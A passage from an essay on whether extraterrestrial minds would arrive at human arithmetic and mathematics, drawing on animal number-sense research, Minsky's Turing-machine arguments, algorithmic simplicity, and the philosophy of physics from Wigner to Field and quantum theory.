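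Similar neurons appear very early in fish. In *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish*, Luu, Nadtochiy and colleagues (2024) recorded activity across the whole brains of larvae while showing them one to five dots in varying sizes and arrangements. Three days after fertilization, about 1,300 of some 14,000 active neurons responded to the number of dots and not to their size or spacing. Of these, 96% responded most strongly to a single dot. By seven days, 14% responded most strongly to two or more. A program trained on recordings from four fish then predicted how many dots a fifth was seeing. It was right 42% of the time for three-day-old fish and 55% for seven-day-olds, against 17% by chance, and most of its errors were close to the correct number. The study tested only five fish of each age, and no study had yet found behavior showing that larvae under a week old can tell numbers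 apart.

### What the bees learned

Bees can use number to find their way. Some bees that had learned to find food after a certain number of landmarks later searched after the same number, though most relied on the distance they had flown. *Counting insects* reports a limit of four landmarks in a laboratory version of the task.

The *Leonardo* argument rests on harder tasks. Howard's group trained bees to choose whichever card had fewer shapes on it. When these bees first saw a blank card, they treated it as fewer than one, which the researchers took as evidence that they grasped zero. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of addition and subtraction in a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance, a bee saw a card with one to five shapes, then chose between two more cards. If the shapes were blue,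 the card with one more shape than the first led to sugar water. If they were yellow, the card with one fewer did. The wrong card led to bitter quinine. Over 100 trials, the average score of 14 bees rose from 50%, or chance, to 80%.

The wrong card could have more shapes than the first card, fewer or the same number, so bees could not succeed by always choosing the larger group, the smaller one or the one most like the first. These controls don't rule out a looser rule than "add one". A bee that chose "slightly more than before" after blue and "slightly fewer" after yellow would also choose correctly, because with such small numbers "slightly more" and "exactly one more" lead to the same card.

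A more basic doubt is whether the bees attended to number at all. When cards have the same total area of black, those with more shapes usually have more edge. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues taught 20 bees to choose either more shapes or fewer, using the same cards as Howard's zero experiment. The bees applied their rule to new shapes 71% of the time. The team then offered them cards that all had two shapes but differed in edge length and in how finely light and dark alternated. Bees following number should have had no preference, but about two-thirds of the choices followed the other features. When the card with three shapes had less edge than the card with two, 63% of choices went against the number rule the bees had been taught.

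The team also reproduced the results of the zero experiment with a model of nine neurons that responds only to spatial frequency, which is how often light and dark alternate across an image. A blank card has no edges and no alternation, so an animal that has learned to prefer less of either will choose it without any idea of zero.

Howard and several colleagues contributed to a reply, *Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the critics' analysis left out the coarse patterns on which bee vision depends. After a recalculation that includes these patterns, it concludes that number explains the bees' choices and spatial frequency does not. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, the lead researcher says that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number". But recalculating spatial frequency does not by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees mostly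 chose against number when edge length pointed the other way. A recent preprint, *A numerical bias in honeybees*, reports that bees give number more weight than size or spacing. Most likely, bees can use several cues and their training determines which one they follow.

If bees judge number, they do it differently from humans. People and other mammals can take in two or three things at a glance, but *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports that bumblebees inspect items one at a time, even when there are only a few, and rarely return to one they have already checked (less than 1% of the time). Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, found that a circuit of four neurons can estimate the number of items if it receives the input that a bee gets from such a flight. They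 suggest that bees may succeed because of how they fly, not because they have any concept of "more" or "zero". Bees may therefore not share the human concept of number, even if they can judge how many items they see.

### Is the agreement independent?

Even if the bees were responding to number, there is a further condition. Agreement between two minds is good evidence of convergence only if neither copied the other and they had no common source. Even among vertebrates, researchers disagree about whether number sense has a common source. Macchinizzi and colleagues describe the regions that hold number neurons in birds and primates as homologous, meaning that both groups inherited those regions from a common ancestor. Zanon and colleagues treat the question as open in their review, but point to differences between the brains of birds, mammals and fish that favor separate origins. Insect brains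 are built on a different plan, so a separate origin seems even likelier for bees, although bees and humans both inherited neurons from a common ancestor.

Two species' number senses may share features that have nothing to do with mathematics, and these can count against the two having arisen independently. Two students may give the same answer because it is right, but if they also share an odd spelling mistake, a teacher will suspect a common source. Humans tend to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, though nothing in arithmetic requires this. Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues (2022) report the same tendency in honeybees in *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, though according to Science News' *Honeybees order numbers from left to right, a study claims*, the idea has critics. Matsushima describes an experiment on 100 chicks,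 half of which were exposed to light in the egg, where one eye faces outward. The light made the two sides of the brain develop differently, and a left-to-right preference came with it. If bees do share this habit, the cause is presumably some asymmetry in the nervous system, and the same may be true of other things that bees and humans have in common.

Bees and humans also live on the same planet, where food, rivals and offspring are separate things that are useful to keep track of. Natural selection could favor that skill in each lineage. This is a kind of convergence, but it supports a prediction only about beings whose surroundings resemble ours.

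Howard's team chose the question, gave the colors their meaning, and trained the bees with sugar and quinine until they performed well. Nobody has seen wild bees add. The experiments therefore show what bees can learn from a species that already has arithmetic, not whether they would arrive at it themselves. Human training is less of a problem for the evidence of number sense in general, which includes the lionesses and the untrained crows.

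Artificial neural networks seemed to offer a case without shared ancestry. In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder examined a network that had been trained only to sort photographs by their contents. Unlike a language model, it had not been trained on human writing about numbers. Yet about a tenth of the units in its last layer responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, much as number neurons do. A later paper, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, reported units that responded most strongly to an empty image.

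Two later results made this less impressive. In 2020 Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu objected that Nasr's team had tested a huge number of units on too few images, so some would appear to prefer a number by luck, and that the same analysis would find "number units" in an untrained network. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues also reported number-tuned units in untrained networks, but regarded them as genuine and as a possible explanation of why newborn animals have number-tuned neurons. (Luck is less of a concern with the zebrafish, because about 1,300 of the 14,000 neurons passed the researchers' threshold and only about 140 would have passed by chance.) If Kim's group is right, rough sensitivity to number can come from the layout of a visual system before it has learned anything. Aliens whose visual systems have a similar layout might have it too, but it is a long way from arithmetic.

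### Quantity or number?

Rafael Núñez, the psychologist who traces mathematics to the human body, thinks researchers have misnamed what they found. In a 2017 article he argued that animals and infants have skills with *quantity*, for which he coined the word "quantical", whereas *number* is exact, relies on symbols and comes from culture. Evolution gave humans the balance and vision that snowboarding requires, but nobody says humans evolved to snowboard. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* likewise warns that calling infant and animal abilities "arithmetic" can lead researchers to misread their data. Even Macchinizzi and colleagues, who are far from skeptical about animals' abilities, call what the chicks do "proto-arithmetic".

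Nieder replied to Núñez that the number of items in a set is a numerical property whether or not the animal has a symbol for it. Number neurons respond to that number even when the size and arrangement of the items change, and Nieder sees human arithmetic as building on this inherited ability. MaBouDi and colleagues, despite their doubts about bees, cite some of the best evidence for his side. Monkeys saw and heard a mixed series of shapes and tones, then matched the total to a picture with the same number of squares. Shapes and tones have no edge length or density in common, so it is hard to see what the monkeys could have used except number.

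Educated adults also still show traces of the approximate system. Even when reading digits, they take longer to decide that 9 is larger than 8 than to decide that 9 is larger than 2. The review by Zanon and colleagues cites studies in which practice at comparing groups of dots improved people's arithmetic with symbols.

This dispute is partly about words. Nieder has a good case that humans use their number sense when they do arithmetic, and Núñez has a good case that having a number sense does not amount to having arithmetic. Núñez's point matters more for predictions about extraterrestrials.

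### The missing idea

Peano's axioms require every number to have exactly one next number. Neither system of number sense contains this idea. Object tracking stops at about four. The approximate system goes on indefinitely, but the animal with the 20% error would pick the larger of 100 and 101 only 51% of the time, so nothing in the system marks 101 as the number after 100.

Children get from number sense to exact numbers by learning a list of words. A toddler can recite "one, two, three" without knowing what the words mean. Over many months she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", and soon afterward she realizes that she can find the size of any group by counting it. But in a 2017 study of 100 children aged four to seven, Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and David Barner found that most did not understand that every number has a next one until about five and a half or six, some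 two years after they had learned to count accurately.

Animals can learn the beginning of such a list. Chimpanzees have matched numerals to quantities and put them in order, and crows have pecked the number of times shown by a numeral, but only after long training. A grey parrot named Alex, who already used the words for one to six correctly, went further. In 2012 the psychologists Irene Pepperberg and Susan Carey reported that, once he had learned that 7 and 8 come next in order, he worked out how many things each stood for without being taught. Children make a similar inference when they learn to count, but Alex made it for only two numerals, which does not show that he knew the list could go on forever.

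The *Leonardo* argument goes furthest beyond its evidence here. Monash Lens claims that the ability to add or subtract one "theoretically allows bees to represent all of the natural numbers". A bee would have to apply the rule repeatedly to its own answers and keep all those answers distinct. Repetition alone is not enough, since the hour hand of a clock also adds one over and over but returns to its starting point after 12 steps. The bees in the maze started from at most five shapes and chose between two answers supplied on cards. Howard and colleagues were more careful in their 2019 paper, where they said that they did not claim to have shown arithmetic more complex than adding and subtracting one.

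Number sense does not seem to lead easily to arithmetic. Mammals, birds and fish all have number sense, and insects may too, but only humans have developed arithmetic, although some of these lineages have had hundreds of millions of years to do so. Even some human societies have managed well with words for only the first few numbers. People who design messages to aliens care only about species that went beyond number sense, and the evidence from bees gives no reason to think that those species would have done so in the way we did.

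## Would any mind with limited resources find arithmetic because it is simple?

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, expected that any mind that evolved far enough would find arithmetic, whatever its ancestry or surroundings. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he based this on two claims, which he called economics and sparseness.

The economics claim is that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and must use them well. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations, so a mind that remembered each scene whole would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. Minsky concluded that a mind has to divide the world into things that persist, look for causes, and break hard problems into smaller goals. Dividing the world into separate things also gives the mind something to count.

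Minsky's sparseness principle is that when two simple processes produce similar results, the results tend to be identical. If so, the simplest ideas have no close alternatives, and two minds that both try simple ideas before complicated ones will find the same few. His main example was arithmetic.

### Machines that count

Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest possible processes one by one. They used Turing machines, imaginary computers that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol such as 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the machine reaches a combination that has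 no entry, it stops. With a suitable table, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a modern computer can.

Here is a table with two states, A and B:

- In state A, if the cell holds 1, leave it and move right. If it holds 0, write 1, move left and switch to B.
- In state B, if the cell holds 1, leave it and move left. If it holds 0, leave it, move right and switch to A.

On a tape of 0s, starting in state A, this machine writes a 1, steps back, reverses direction, crosses the 1 and writes another. It keeps moving back and forth, adding a 1 to the row on each trip.

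Among the first few thousand machines that Minsky and Bobrow examined, some stopped, many erased their input and most soon began repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a row of symbols by one, over and over. Minsky called them A-machines and saw them as the beginnings of arithmetic. He expected machines that count in some other way to appear only much later in the list, so any mind would find many A-machines first.

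Work on the Busy Beaver problem has now produced a far larger census. The problem asks for the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, starting on a tape of 0s. To answer this for five states, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, had to work out whether each five-state machine ever stops. Leaving out duplicates and irrelevant variants, there were 181,385,789 machines. Software checked the whole proof. About 27% of the machines stop, the slowest after 47,176,870 steps. Of those that never stop, more than 95% fall into a loop that repeats either exactly or a little further along the tape.

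So far this agrees with Minsky, but the remaining six million or so machines are more varied. "Bouncers" sweep back and forth and leave an ever longer pattern, as the two-state machine above does. "Counters" write the numbers in order, in notations that include base 2, base 3 and one built on the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where each number is the sum of the two before it. In that notation 17 is 13 + 3 + 1, written 100101, whereas in base 2 it is 10001. Some machines run two counters at once, and others draw fractals. Blanchard and colleagues warn against taking these families too seriously, because machines that work differently can leave similar-looking traces.

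Minsky's finding that all the interesting machines do the same thing therefore does not extend to five states, though it may well hold for the few thousand he looked at. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics*, likewise found that the first few thousand Turing machines do only simple things, but that some later ones do more complicated things. The variety among counters does little to weaken Minsky's conclusion about arithmetic, since a base-2 counter and a Fibonacci counter go through the same numbers in the same order. They do so by different methods, as neural networks trained on the same task sometimes do. Smaller machines also compute the same functions in different ways. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity* (2011) counted 3,886 different functions that three-state machines compute, and 12,824 different algorithms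 for computing them.

Once machines have six states, whether they stop can depend on unsolved problems about numbers. One of them, Antihydra, depends on a sequence that starts at 8. Each even number is multiplied by 3/2. Each odd number is multiplied by 3, reduced by 1 and then halved. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine stops only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. That looks overwhelmingly unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

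One might object that humans read the numbers into these machines. Wolfram makes this point in *Showing Off to the Universe* with a set of simple programs that all double the length of their input. A human soon notices the doubling, but beings with a different intellectual history might have no way to talk about it. We don't say that a crystal does arithmetic when it grows layer by layer, and a machine that lengthens a row of 1s is likewise counting only for someone who takes the row to stand for a number.

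### Trying to bend arithmetic

Minsky's other evidence came from trying to change arithmetic slightly. Suppose we leave out 4, so that the numbers run 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on. By Peano's rule for addition, 2 + 2 is the next number after 2 + 1, which is 3, and the next number after 3 is now 5. So 2 + 2 = 5, which makes 5 even, and 7 and 9 are even too. Adding 5 to itself gives 9, while 6 is prime and 7 is 2 × 3. The change has only renamed the numbers, since 5 now has the properties 4 used to have, 6 has those of 5, and so on.

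If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would give 0 = 6, and the numbers would go round like the hours on a six-hour clock. Then 4 + 5 would equal 3, which is smaller than either 4 or 5. Minsky granted that mathematicians have some use for such systems, but thought them useless for keeping track of real things.

This second argument assumes that we can still subtract. Without subtraction, setting 139 equal to 145 does much less damage to arithmetic. If the numbers run as usual up to 144 and then go back to 139, they form a long tail with a loop of six at the end. Every sum with an answer up to 144 comes out as usual. The system breaks only one of Peano's axioms, the rule that different numbers have different next numbers, because 139 comes next after both 138 and 144. A shepherd with 100 sheep would notice nothing wrong, but one who had 144 and bought another would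 record 139.

Arithmetic therefore has close rivals. Minsky claimed that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". The system with the loop is arbitrary, since nothing about counting suggests turning back at 139, but it is not very complicated. Describing it takes the rules of ordinary counting plus two numbers for where the loop begins and ends. A mind that tries simpler rules first would still reach ordinary counting before it reached this system.

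### How simple is simple?

Minsky did not say how to measure simplicity, but mathematicians had worked out a way in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. Short programs are also scarce. There are only 1,023 strings of 0s and 1s shorter than ten bits, but 1,048,576 strings of exactly twenty bits, so at most about one in a thousand twenty-bit strings can have a program shorter than ten bits. Minsky described the same scarcity when he wrote that there are not enough small sets of rules to generate most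 large worlds.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much. Suppose a string has a 500-bit program in language A. We can write an interpreter in language B that carries out instructions written in A, and attach the 500-bit program to it. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, the string's complexity in B is at most 2,500 bits. The same interpreter works for every string, so switching from A to B adds at most 2,000 bits. *Law without law* (2017) states the general result, in which the constant depends on the two machines and not on the string.

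In 1974 the mathematician Leonid Levin proved another theorem, which connects simplicity with probability. It concerns programs written by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a particular thirty-bit program about once in a billion. Levin showed that the probability of an output, summed over all the programs that print it, is 2 to the power of minus its complexity, give or take a constant factor. So if one string's shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's, the string is roughly a million times less likely to appear.

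Small machines show a similar bias. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) describes running all 7,529,536 three-state machines, counted slightly differently. Of these, 2,146,912 stopped, and they printed only 126 different strings. About half of the machines that stopped did so after one step, when they could have written only one symbol.

The same may hold for processes outside computer science, such as the evolution of a brain. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) describes findings that many processes which turn inputs into outputs rarely produce complicated outputs. But *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that this is expected only if the process is itself simple, because a sufficiently complicated process could favor any output. Some simple outputs are also improbable, as *Low complexity,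 low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains.

This last result matters most for Minsky's argument. Even if evolution and learning are biased toward simplicity, it follows only that they will seldom find a very complicated idea by chance. They might also seldom find some simple ideas, and arithmetic could be one of them.

### Simple in which language?

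The constant in the language theorem hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter a lot for the beginnings of arithmetic, which are very short. The two-state machine described earlier has four rules, each with three yes-or-no choices (write 0 or 1, move left or right, enter A or B), so 12 bits specify it. If translating from our "language" to another mind's takes 2,000 bits, the theorem allows an idea that takes 12 bits in ours to take up to 2,012 in theirs.

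In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a neutral language by letting universal computers imitate one another at random. His idea was that unnatural computers would be hard to imitate and so would rarely come up. He proved that the process never settles into a stable set of probabilities, and he suggests that every other attempt to get rid of the constants must also fail.

The choice of language has affected actual searches for mathematical ideas. Minsky cited AM, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, which rediscovered many ideas from arithmetic, including prime numbers. In 1984, however, Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that small random changes to a definition often produce another interesting one. Turing machines are not neutral either,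 because Turing modeled them on a person calculating with pencil and paper. They work in separate steps on separate cells of a tape, so it is not very surprising that some of them count.

Searches for axiom systems show the same effect. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram listed systems built from a single logical operation and found the rules of ordinary logic among the simplest few thousand. *thoughts the unreasonable effectiveness of maths* gives an account by his former collaborator Jonathan Gorard of a later search, in which most systems produced nothing interesting. Group theory appeared at about number 30,000 and logic at about 50,000, much later than in Wolfram's list. A group is a collection with an operation that can always be undone, such as the rotations of a square. A search that finds groups has not necessarily found arithmetic, since the hours on a clock form a group under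 addition just as the positive and negative whole numbers do.

### An arbitrary corner?

Wolfram came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Minsky. He looked for a general property that would set apart the axiom systems humans use, but for almost any property he tried, he found other systems that shared it, some of them quite simple. He concluded that history alone determines which systems mathematicians study, and that others could support new fields just as rich. In a 2016 interview in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, he applied this view to aliens. He called binary numbers a historical accident, and said that François Viète, a sixteenth-century pioneer of algebra, probably would not have known what they were.

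Minsky and Wolfram are partly answering different questions. Wolfram is right that there are many possible rules humans have never studied, but Minsky's claim is about what a mind would find first. Wolfram's binary example also shows less than he suggests, because Viète knew all the numbers that binary numerals represent.

There is also evidence that the part of mathematics humans have explored is not entirely arbitrary. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that human mathematics is the part of all possible mathematics that people can shorten by giving names to things. Writing a million as strokes takes a million marks, but with names for ten, a hundred and so on, it takes seven digits. By contrast, when the order of symbols matters, even a fairly large stock of names shortens a typical long string only by a fixed factor. The paper also examines MathLib,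 a library of computer-checkable mathematics in which mathematicians define new terms using older ones, in many layers. Written out without any of these terms, entries roughly double in length with each layer, and the longest would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The entries people write stay about the same length in every layer.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that AI systems perhaps a billion times faster than humans would have to keep to the same kind of mathematics, because they could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps either. This is close to Minsky's point about limited resources, but measurements now support it. Those measurements come from a library that humans wrote, so they do not rule out other regions of mathematics that compress just as well and that another civilization might have developed instead.

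### Simple for a brain

Counting may be simple for a machine and still be hard for a brain. Minsky warned that introspection does not reveal which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to humans but takes very complex machinery in the brain, and he thought some aliens might find it astonishing. Counting shows the opposite mismatch. A Turing machine can add one forever with a 12-bit table, and it would need a longer table to imitate the rough estimates of a monkey or a crow. Yet brains evolved the rough estimates, while human children who already count accurately may take another two years to grasp that every number has a next one. If evolution searched through ideas in the order of Minsky's list, exact counting should have evolved early and many times.

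Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and wrote that he was pretending, for brevity, that things were clearer than they are. He also thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Later, we might find their interests unintelligible, though he hoped they would keep whatever they had once used to track time and space. He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas come in many variants. Still, his intuition was that it would support the whole of Freudenthal's Lincos, including its scenes of social interaction. He had found A-machines that supported his claim about arithmetic, but he offered no comparable evidence for promises or obligations.

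## Does the physical world force any mind to discover the same mathematics?

Minsky's argument was about how minds search for ideas. But as far as astronomers can tell, the laws of physics are the same in distant galaxies as here, so minds everywhere also have the same laws to study. Perhaps any species that investigates nature closely enough will need the mathematics we use. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (Wigner, 1960), by the physicist Eugene Wigner, is famous for describing how well mathematics fits nature, but it also gives a good reason to doubt that only one kind of mathematics would fit.

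### Wigner's keys

Mathematicians take elementary arithmetic and geometry from everyday experience, but according to Wigner, they choose most of their more advanced concepts because these allow clever and beautiful arguments. Physicists then find that the same concepts describe nature, often far more accurately than the original evidence would have led them to expect.

Newton's law of gravity was one of Wigner's examples. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the center of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth at 1/3,600 the rate of a dropped rock, or about 0.0027 meters per second per second. That is almost exactly the acceleration its orbit requires. Newton could verify his law only to within about 4%. By Wigner's time, physicists had found it accurate to within a ten-thousandth of one percent, at least 40,000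 times better.

In another example, from 1925, Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's new rules for calculating with atoms matched the rules for multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had long studied. Heisenberg had assumed that electrons move in regularly repeating ways, as the single electron in hydrogen does in the older physics. The two electrons in helium do not, so his original rules made no sense for helium. Physicists applied the matrix theory to helium anyway, and the lowest energy they calculated matched the measured value to within the accuracy of the measurements, one part in ten million.

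Wigner compared physicists to a man opening several doors with a bunch of keys, who always finds the right key on the first or second try and begins to doubt that each door has only one key. Similarly, the success of Newton's law is evidence that our mathematics can describe nature, but not that only our mathematics can. A student had asked Wigner how we know that a theory built around the phenomena we ignore would not explain as much as ours. Wigner admitted that we have no definite evidence ruling out such a theory. He also pointed out that physicists used two very different kinds of mathematics, a curved four-dimensional space for relativity and an infinite-dimensional one for quantum theory, and had not united them.

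### Explanations and their predictions

One explanation for why mathematics fits the physical world is that physicists study the problems their mathematics can handle. Hamming (1980), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, retells the astronomer Arthur Eddington's story of men who fished with a net and concluded from their catch that the fish in the sea have a minimum size. Physicists also change the mathematics when it doesn't work. Ordinary numbers were not enough to describe forces, so physicists turned to vectors, which have a direction as well as a size. Similarly, Hamming's book on codes mostly uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. If this kind of selection is the whole explanation, aliens with different mathematics would study different problems, and their physics could be as successful as ours while having little in common with it.

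Hamming suspected that physicists put some laws into nature themselves. Anything that spreads out evenly in three-dimensional space thins out with the square of the distance, because the area of a sphere grows that way, so he thought that experiments on Newton's law of gravity mostly test whether space is Euclidean. But some observations have contradicted physicists' expectations. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's law allows. Nobody had put that discrepancy into the theory, and it went unexplained until Einstein developed a new theory of gravity. Hamming concluded that all his explanations together, including selection and evolution, were not enough to account for how well mathematics works.

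Another possibility is that mathematics fits the world because people learned it there. The physicist Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, regards mathematics as partly a human construction, a descriptive language flexible enough to suit many situations. On this view, we should expect species that deal with separate, lasting objects to have arithmetic, while a mind that lived as part of a fluid, as the physicist Carlo Rovelli imagines, might not. We should expect less agreement in more advanced mathematics. Jannes adds that whether mathematics is independent of the observer is partly an empirical question, and that no animal we know of has gone much beyond basic counting. This is weak evidence for his view, because animals also lack a theory of stars, and nobody concludes from this that stars are a human construction. Stronger evidence would be a species with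 advanced mathematics that differed from ours.

Tegmark expects everyone who explores mathematics to find the same main structures, and he thinks mathematics fits the universe because the universe is a mathematical structure. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) begins by assuming that a physical reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it must then make sense to aliens or supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so it cannot depend on words such as "particle". It can describe only a set of things with no properties except their relations to one another, which mathematicians call a structure. The equations 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0 describe a structure with two elements. The rules for adding even and odd numbers match these equations if 0 stands for even and 1 for odd, since an odd number plus an odd number is even. Tegmark holds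 that two structures whose relations match exactly are the same structure, and therefore that a universe matching a structure exactly is that structure.

*Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that reality must have a fully objective description but rejects the last step, because the argument shows at most that the universe has a mathematical structure, not that it is one. A light switch has the two-element structure just described, since flipping it twice is the same as leaving it alone, but it is also made of plastic and metal. Jannes objects that a weight on an ideal spring and one on a less regular spring can have the same mathematical description, although they behave differently. Tegmark could reply that these descriptions leave out each weight's relations to its surroundings, which a complete theory would include.

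Even if Tegmark is right, his argument predicts only that minds with a complete theory of the universe would have the same theory. Nobody has such a theory. Tegmark regards present physics as simple structures that approximate parts of a more complicated structure, and two civilizations could approximate different parts.

### Is proof a matter of physics?

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks physical law determines what anyone can find out about mathematics, but not what is true in it. Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, observe that people learn about numbers only through physical objects, such as fingers, tally sticks, computers and brains. We trust a computer's answer because we trust our theory of how its parts behave. Deutsch (2008), in *What is Computation?*, concludes that "proof is 100% physics".

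He imagines a world whose basic laws involve the question "does this program stop?" as ours involve rates of change. Its inhabitants could build a device that answers the question and use it to find out whether Antihydra stops, which we might never be able to prove, though Antihydra itself would behave the same in both worlds. Physics also affects which problems are easy. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the prime factors of a very large number, but in 1994 Peter Shor found one for quantum computers. Deutsch and colleagues argue that if a quantum computer proved a theorem this way, a written list of all the steps might not fit in the observable universe.

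Logicians and philosophers have objected to Deutsch's argument. On a mailing list for researchers in the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow wrote that Deutsch, not the mathematicians, had the misconceptions. Gordeew (2020), in *David Deutsch's claim about "mathematicians' misconception"*, agreed, and added that logicians have several competing accounts of inference and proof that most physicists have never heard of. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that no force prevents engineers from building a machine that solves the halting problem, because nothing would count as such a machine. That is right about machines that follow Turing's rules, since Turing's proof is pure logic. But Deutsch has a point, because whether anything in nature can compute by other rules is a question for physics.

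His view predicts a good deal of agreement among minds in our own universe, because they live under the same physical laws and so face the same limits on computation. With enough time and memory, they could check any proof that we can, though they might not want to.

### Gravity without numbers

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field showed that physicists could do without numbers in at least one theory by rewriting Newton's theory of gravity without them. He was replying to an argument by the philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Hilary Putnam that science needs numbers, so anyone who believes in electrons should also believe that numbers exist.

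Physicists normally label each point of space and time with four numbers, three for the place and one for the moment. The labels depend on the starting point and the units. Suppose three fence posts stand in a row, one meter apart. One surveyor records them at 0, 1 and 2 meters, while another, who measures in feet from a different starting point, records different numbers. Both agree that the middle post is *between* the other two and that the two gaps are *equal*. Field kept these relations and dropped the labels. He can still express "three times as far" by saying that two points divide the distance from A to D into three equal gaps.

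He applied betweenness to points of space-time, each of which is a place at a moment. One point lies between two others if an object moving steadily in a straight line could pass through it on the way from one to the other. He also used the relation of simultaneity, and compared distances only between simultaneous points.

Field treated the gravitational potential, roughly the energy a kilogram would have at a given place, in a similar way. Instead of giving each point a potential, he compared points, saying for example that the potential differs as much between A and B as between C and D. He did the same for density. In the usual version of Newton's theory, the potential curves in proportion to the density of matter, and a falling body accelerates in the direction in which the potential drops fastest. Field restated both laws as comparisons between points. He then proved that any world that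 obeys his laws can be assigned numbers that make Newton's usual equations true, and that two such assignments differ only in matters such as units and starting points. He concluded that numbers shorten the reasoning but add nothing to what the theory implies about the physical world.

Critics replied that Field had kept more mathematics than he admitted. Michael Resnik objected that Field's theory needs as many points as there are real numbers, arranged in the same way. Field considers these points physical, which is a strong assumption about space. Stewart Shapiro showed in 1983 that one can rebuild arithmetic inside Field's theory, roughly by calling one point 0 and marking off equal steps from it. By Gödel's theorem, some statement about points then follows from Field's axioms together with set theory, but not from the axioms alone. Field can avoid this with a stronger logic that deals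 with arbitrary regions of space, but then no list of rules captures everything that follows from his axioms. David Malament doubted that the method would work for quantum theory, which does not simply assign values to points.

An alien physics without numbers is less strange than it sounds, since Newton presented much of his own theory as proportions between lengths and areas, in the manner of Greek geometry. Aliens could have a theory of gravity as accurate as his without the concept of a numerical coordinate. If Shapiro is right, though, their theory of space would still contain arithmetic that they could discover.

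### Does quantum theory need complex numbers?

Complex numbers offer a sharper test because physicists have tried to determine by experiment whether physics needs them. A complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are ordinary ("real") numbers and i is the square root of −1. Wigner wrote that nothing in our experience suggests such numbers, yet their use in quantum theory "comes close to being a necessity".

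Physicists use complex numbers for amplitudes, and they calculate probabilities by squaring an amplitude's size. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of a half-silvered mirror, which lets a photon through half the time and reflects it the other half. After two such mirrors in a row, the photon always comes out the same way, though one might expect it to come out either way equally often. Two routes lead to the other exit, with amplitudes i/√2 × i/√2 = −1/2 and 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. These add up to zero, so the photon never arrives there.

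This example needs only a minus sign. If one of the mirror's four amplitudes is −1/√2 and the other three are 1/√2, the routes cancel just as well without i. A complex number is a pair of real numbers with a special rule for multiplying, so anyone can rewrite the theory of a single quantum system using only real numbers.

Real and complex amplitudes lead to different results when systems are combined. In standard quantum theory, which uses complex amplitudes, specifying the state of the simplest system takes four real numbers, including one for total probability, and specifying the state of a pair takes 16. Since 16 is 4 × 4, comparing measurements on the separate parts can reveal everything about the pair. In a theory that allows only real amplitudes, one system takes three numbers and a pair takes ten. Because 3 × 3 is only 9, measurements on the separate parts can't reveal everything about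 the pair, even when compared.

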